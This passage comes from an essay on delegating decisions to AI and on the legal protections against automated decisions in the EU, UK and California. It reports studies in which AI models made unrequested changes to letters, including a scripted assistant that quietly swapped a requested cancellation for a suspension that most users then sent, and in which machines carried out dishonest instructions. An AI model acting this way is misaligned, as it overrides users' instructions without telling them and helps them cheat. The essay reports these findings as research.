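A user who hands over a task may still check the result. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for giving a tool a narrow part of a problem, such as the arithmetic, while keeping control of the reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast this with "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, overriding both their intuition and their deliberation.

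Three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants used an adapted form of the Cognitive Reflection Test. The original test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Such puzzles are well suited to studying what people review, because most adults could check an answer in a minute if they tried, whereas a patient who accepts a diagnosis may have no way to check it.

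According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences people's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Experiments with puzzles can't establish that on their own, because people may be more careful with their own money, or less careful when they are tired and have already seen many similar answers that day.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people become less willing to admit ignorance after AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and they have a financial incentive to be accurate. People usually ask for a second opinion when they realise that they don't know the answer. Someone who has an answer from an AI may never realise this, and so may not have the answer reviewed.

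Designers have tried to make people check AI advice more carefully. Wheeler and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations without making the joint decisions more accurate. "Cognitive forcing functions", which make users stop and examine the advice, can reduce excessive reliance, but they also make the system less convenient. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares two of these with no intervention and records how many people change their minds about whether an AI's plan is ready to use. A changed rating shows that someone reconsidered the plan, but not that the new rating is better, so the study also measures the accuracy of people's feedback.

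Not checking is sometimes reasonable, and Lange would allow it when there is no sign of trouble. But it would be worrying if people also missed signs of trouble.

### Asking an assistant to change course

Being able to take back a decision is worth less to a user if her assistant acts on the picture it has built up of her instead of her latest instruction. Yang (2026) calls this "relational schema lock-in" in *When History Overrides Intent*.

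Yang first tested six AI models. Each discussed a personnel decision for ten rounds with a simulated executive, who then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the view the two had been developing. The models wrote it in 197 of 270 runs, from 4 of 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all 45 for GPT-5.5. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without the earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times, so the models weren't objecting to the decision itself. Of the 197 texts written after the conversation, 71 contained changes the executive hadn't requested, most of which softened the message.

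The main experiment tested what people do when this happens. Yang asked 360 American adults to imagine that they had invested $10,000 in a new company. They worked with an assistant on a letter recommending the company to other investors, and sent it. Then the lead investor pulled out most of its money. Every participant chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment. The assistant's replies followed one of six scripts:

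| What the assistant did | People | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 60 | 53 | 0 | 7 |
| Asked whether they wanted to hear its view first | 61 | 37 | 0 | 24 |
| Openly resisted, citing their earlier work together | 57 | 34 | 0 | 23 |
| Questioned the decision without citing that work | 60 | 33 | 0 | 27 |
| Questioned it by citing the person's own main reason for investing | 62 | 29 | 0 | 33 |
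| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 60 | 7 | 45 | 8 |

In the last group, 45 of 60 people sent a letter that didn't do what they had asked for. The whole letter was on the screen, and anyone who asked for the letter to announce their exit received a corrected version. These participants were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than people whose assistant had obeyed. Open resistance stopped many people from sending anything, but those who did send a letter sent the one they had asked for.

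It is less clear how many of the 45 were misled. Afterwards, 34 said they now wanted a suspension and 11 said they still wanted to cancel. Some of the 34 may have read the letter and liked the idea, much as some people in the Singapore study came to agree with an AI proxy's recommendation. Others may have adjusted their stated wishes to match what they had just sent. Even in the group whose assistant obeyed, 26 of 60 ended up preferring suspension, so the decision to cancel was fairly weak to begin with. The money was also imaginary, and nobody could edit the letter directly. Still, the 11 people who sent a suspension but said they wanted to cancel could have revoked their earlier choice but did not.

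An assistant may sometimes have good reason to hold a person to an earlier instruction. Yang also describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn to do it himself. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. He had authorised the refusal in advance, as Ulysses did with his crew, whereas the investors had given no such authorisation. Yang recommends that an assistant point out any important departure from an instruction separately from the letter and get the user's explicit approval for it.

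### Instructions that leave the cheating unsaid

Delegation can also change what people are willing to have done for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people instructed machines to do tasks that rewarded cheating.

According to a preprint of the study, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, people requested cheating more often when they could get a dishonest result without telling the machine what to do, either by choosing examples for it to learn from or by setting it a general goal. Ana might never tell her software to invent a business expense, for example, but she might tell it to get her the largest possible refund and not ask how. The effect appeared whether people chose to delegate or had to, so it can't be only that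 dishonest people are keener to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues also let people give instructions in ordinary language, to machines or to other people. People did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. But they report that machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

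Ellerman's hired criminal could have refused to take part, and some people in his position do. When Ana replaces a human accountant with software, she may lose somebody who would have refused to help her cheat. She also becomes the only accountable person directly involved, so Kuflik's duty of oversight falls more heavily on her, while a vague instruction makes it easier for her not to check the software's work. The experiments don't show why people set general goals. Some may have wanted to avoid feeling responsible, and others may have found it quicker.

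### Losing control without agreeing to it

Ana's contract of obedience required a signature, but she could also lose control over her money through a series of small decisions, none of them about giving up control.

Suppose she begins by checking every decision her software makes. It gets 8 per cent of them wrong, each mistake costs her £50, and she spots 80 per cent of the mistakes. On average, a check saves her 0.08 × 0.8 × £50 = £3.20. If it takes five minutes and she values her time at £24 an hour, it costs her £2, so checking is worth it. Two years later she is out of practice and spots only 40 per cent of the mistakes. A check now saves her £1.60, less than the £2 it costs, so she sensibly stops. If the software then gets worse and makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time, a check would save her £4 even with her weaker skills. But she doesn't know this, because she no longer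 checks. By the time she finds out, she may need weeks of study before she can manage her money again.

She hasn't waived or alienated her right to govern her own life, and she can still switch the software off, so a rule that nobody can alienate that right wouldn't protect her. But she now governs less of her life in practice, and she has lost some of the ability she would need to regain that control. She didn't consent to this outcome, because each time she was only deciding whether one more check was worth five minutes.

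Losing a skill doesn't always have this effect. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who rely on satellite navigation may forget how to find their way by the stars but can still go wherever they like. The loss matters when a person needs the skill to understand her situation, judge it by her own values or act on that judgement. Ana needs to know enough about money to recognise a bad investment, but not how to calculate compound interest by hand.

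The evidence is strongest for people failing to check. In Yang's experiment, most people in one group sent a letter that didn't carry out their instruction, although they could all have read it first. Wheeler and colleagues also cite a survey in which office workers who had more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. But the experiment lasted about a quarter of an hour and the survey relied on self-reports, so neither shows that the same person checks less after two years than at the start.

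There is less evidence that skills fade. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had saved time in similar subjects without the same decline in retention. The study's explanation is that students handed over the reasoning, which the older tools had left to them. This would explain the difference and why the effect depended on supervision, but it is inferred from the pattern of results. The students were also still acquiring the skill, which is different from losing one they already had. An adult who has managed her own money for twenty years may forget much more slowly.

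The evidence that going back is hard is weaker still. Among the Claude conversations, the researchers studied 3,850 with moderate or severe signs of dependence. Some of these users asked whether to shower or eat first, said they couldn't think without the AI, or worried about running out of messages. But about a quarter of the conversations came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed, so in many cases their difficulties may have come before the dependence. A person can also be distressed at the thought of losing an assistant and still cope without it, and nobody in the study had to give it up.

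To test the whole sequence, researchers would have to follow new users for a year or two, measure their skills at the start and end, count how often the users checked the AI's work, and then take the AI away for a week.

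## Which legal protections against automated decisions a person can waive

Ana can switch off her own software, but not the software a bank uses to decide whether to lend to her. That decision was never hers to give up, because banks choose their borrowers. The law can give her a right about how the bank decides, and lawmakers may or may not let her waive it. The law protects her less when software acts on her behalf and she has to pay for whatever it buys, even though her autonomy, meaning her right to govern her own life, is more directly at stake then.

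### Consent under Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data, limits the automated decisions that institutions can make about people. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or significantly affects the person. *Rights of the data subject*, the chapter that contains the article, allows software to decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

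Suppose Ana lives in Dublin, applies for a loan and agrees to let software alone decide. For that application, she has waived the GDPR's general protection against fully automated decisions. She can withdraw her consent at any time, but this doesn't undo a decision the bank has already made. If the software rejects her application, the bank must still let her ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes these safeguards as mandatory even where the automated decision is lawful, so a clause waiving them shouldn't release the bank from providing them.

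Under the consent exception, then, a person can waive the protection against automated decisions but not the right to have a human review them. That right is discretionary in Feinberg's sense, because Ana may accept the refusal and never speak to anyone. It is also only procedural, since a reviewer may refuse her again. But Ana will have had an answer from somebody who can give reasons and weigh an objection that the software wasn't built to consider.

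The other exceptions fit this description less well. Under the contract exception, the bank has to show that the automated decision is necessary, but it doesn't need Ana's consent to it, so she keeps the safeguards without having waived anything. If a national law authorises the decision, that law must include suitable measures to protect her, but Article 22 doesn't require those measures to include human intervention. Ana's core protection is therefore less secure when a legislature authorises the automated decision than when she agrees to it herself.

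### When a score counts as a decision

An institution might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrets. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

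According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, Article 22 applies only to a decision about an individual that rests solely on automated processing and affects the person legally or significantly. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, and refusing credit is a significant enough effect, so the dispute was about whether a score is a decision. The court held that it is one if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary by London barristers, cites the court's remark that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court then sent the case back to Wiesbaden, where, according to the law firm Michalsons, German judges had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

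The ruling also affects what counts as a waiver. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* reports that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which nobody has to invoke. So although the article uses the word "right", Ana is protected even if she doesn't object, and the bank can't treat her silence as permission.

The court gave no figure for how strongly a bank must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. It surely does if a loan officer departs from it in 2 cases out of 100, and probably doesn't if he departs from it in 30. An officer who knows that the score predicts repayment better than he does has a good reason to follow it every time, just as Ana had a good reason to follow her financial adviser. But once he does, his signature no longer protects the applicant. The ruling therefore makes sense, since people need to be able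 to contest whatever settles their case.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The draft would let an institution rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Under the present wording, Ana can argue that a bank which could have used a loan officer didn't need to use software alone, but that argument would fail under the draft. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

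The governments of the member states, meeting as the Council, seem to have had doubts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that an early Council draft appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council did not agree its negotiating position until 21 October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported the next day that negotiations with the European Parliament would start once the Parliament had its own position. The original Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

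### Britain keeps the core

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

If Ana moves to London and applies for a loan, the bank may generally let software decide without her consent and without showing that automation is necessary. It must tell her about the decision and let her respond to it, have a person intervene, and contest the result. If the decision uses sensitive information, such as data about her health or religion, the old kind of restriction still applies, and software may decide alone only if she explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either needed for a contract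 or permitted by law.

Britain has therefore removed most of the waivable protection and kept the core safeguards. This is a real loss for someone who would have refused consent and had a loan officer decide instead. Someone who would have agreed to anything to get the loan loses less, because her safeguards are about the same as before.

A weakness of the British rules is that ministers can change who gets the safeguards. The safeguards apply only when a decision is made without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about what counts as meaningful. If they decided that a ten-second check was enough, a bank that made such checks would owe Ana none of the safeguards. The police may also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as public security, but they must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon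 as reasonably practicable.

### California lets people opt out

California's default is the opposite of the EU's. The *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), from the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, let a business use automated technology for significant decisions unless the person opts out. Significant decisions are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, including the opt-out.

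Under the regulations, a decision falls outside these rules only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An employee who approves refusals too quickly to analyse them wouldn't qualify.

Once the rules apply, if a person opts out after a business has started processing, the business must stop using the technology on her within 15 business days. It generally has to wait at least a year before asking her to change her mind, and it may not retaliate against her. But a business needn't offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The business chooses between the two, so Ana may be unable to avoid the software and only able to challenge its decision afterwards.

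Employers have a wider exception. They may use software to assess whether applicants can do a job, or to assign work and set pay, without letting people opt out or appeal, as long as the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant can still ask for an explanation, but that is much less than Article 22 gives her, and people who need a job often can't easily go elsewhere.

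According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, any contract term that claims to waive or limit a person's rights under the state's privacy law is void, but people may still choose not to opt out of having their data sold. The ban on waivers should cover automated decisions too, because the right to opt out of them comes from regulations made under the same law. If so, a borrower could let a lender's software assess her every year, but she couldn't sign away her right to opt out later.

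| Place | If the person does nothing | What she can change | What an agreement can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Software may not decide alone unless a contract or a law allows it | She can permit it by explicit consent | Under consent or contract: human intervention, a chance to respond and a right to contest |
| UK | Software may usually decide alone | She can permit the use of sensitive data by explicit consent | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest |
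| California, from 2027 | Software may decide alone | She can opt out, unless an exception applies | The opt-out or human appeal, where the rules provide one, and an explanation |

### When the software is her own

All these rules protect people from other people's software. If Ana uses her own software to shop, American law mainly protects the seller. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under Section 14, electronic agents (programs that act or respond without a person reviewing each step) can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. So if Ana's program and a shop's program agree on a price for a fridge without her knowledge, she is probably bound by the contract.

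The official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool, rather than an agent in the sense that an estate agent is, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The intention to make a contract comes from setting up the program and using it. Ellerman argued that a hired man can never really become a tool, but treating a program as one requires no pretence. The commentary also discusses the future possibility of programs that learn from experience, and leaves it to the courts to adapt the definition.

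This rule makes sense for sellers, who couldn't do business with programs if any buyer could cancel by saying she hadn't looked. But it leaves background oversight entirely to Ana. She can switch the program off, as she could withdraw a human agent's authority, but the contracts it has already made will still bind her.

Section 10 gives some relief for errors, mostly to people who make the mistake themselves. Suppose Ana types 100 instead of 10 when ordering bags of coffee on a shop's website. If the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel the order, provided she tells the shop promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the coffee, and hasn't drunk any. The shop can't remove this protection in its terms and conditions. If the site asked her to confirm 100 bags and she clicked "yes", the protection doesn't apply.

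Now suppose that Ana asked for 10 bags and her own program ordered 100. She made no error in dealing with the shop, so she must rely on the ordinary law of mistake. A court will usually release one mistaken party only if the other had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. It may also refuse if she accepted the risk, and the shop will argue that she did by letting the program buy without a limit. A shopkeeper who received an order for 100 bags from a private customer might have phoned to check, but if the shop is automated too, perhaps nobody there had reason to know of the mistake.

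A case from Singapore shows how costly this can be. In 2017 a fault on the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2, a trading firm that had gained from them, sued. In 2020 Singapore's highest court held that Quoine had no right to cancel. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, and found he hadn't known that such a mistake would occur. American courts needn't follow this ruling, but they will face the same difficulty in deciding whose knowledge counts when programs make the trades.

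Ana also can't waive her right under the Act to refuse to do other transactions electronically after agreeing to do one that way. She can, however, bargain for better terms than section 14 gives her. For example, she and the shop could agree that no order above $200 binds her until she has confirmed it herself, which would protect her far better than the law of mistake.

### Whether people can refuse

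A waiver means little if the person couldn't have refused it. Suppose Ana's bank in Dublin will consider her for a loan only if she agrees to a decision by software alone. When European courts judge whether she consented freely, they must consider whether the bank made its service conditional on her consent to data processing that the contract doesn't need. California's regulations list "requiring consumers to consent to processing when such consent cannot be freely given" among the harms that a business may consider when it assesses the risks of its plans. This is weaker than a ban because the business itself decides how much weight to give the harm.

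Ana's freedom to go to another lender, as she could if she disliked the interest rate, doesn't show that the bank owes her nothing. If Article 22 already gives her a right not to have software alone decide her application, a bank that makes her waive that right before it will consider her is bargaining with something that already belongs to her. This is much the same reason that Hyams's man in the hole needn't pay the person who pushed him in, although the bank hasn't put Ana in a similar position.

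The structure of Article 22 strengthens this point. If software has to make the decision for the contract to work, the bank can rely on the contract exception and does not need Ana's consent. It needs her consent mainly when a person could decide instead. In those cases the bank could usually offer her a decision by a person, so its refusal to do so is hard to justify as necessary.

The bank may still object that loan officers are expensive. Suppose review by a loan officer costs €15 per application, and one applicant in 20 asks for it. That averages 75 cents per applicant, which is no reason to turn anyone away from a mortgage. For a €50 advance until payday, €15 may be more than the lender earns, and if half of the applicants wanted a loan officer, the lender might have to close. Ana's consent to an automated decision could then be free even though she can't get the advance without consenting,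 provided she can manage without the money or borrow elsewhere.

Competition gives her little protection if every bank in the country relies on the same agency's score, because she can refuse one bank's terms and still be scored by the same software at the next. She will also have trouble refusing if she needs the loan to keep her home. In such cases I would put little weight on her consent and much more on safeguards that don't depend on it, above all a reviewer with enough time and authority to change the decision.
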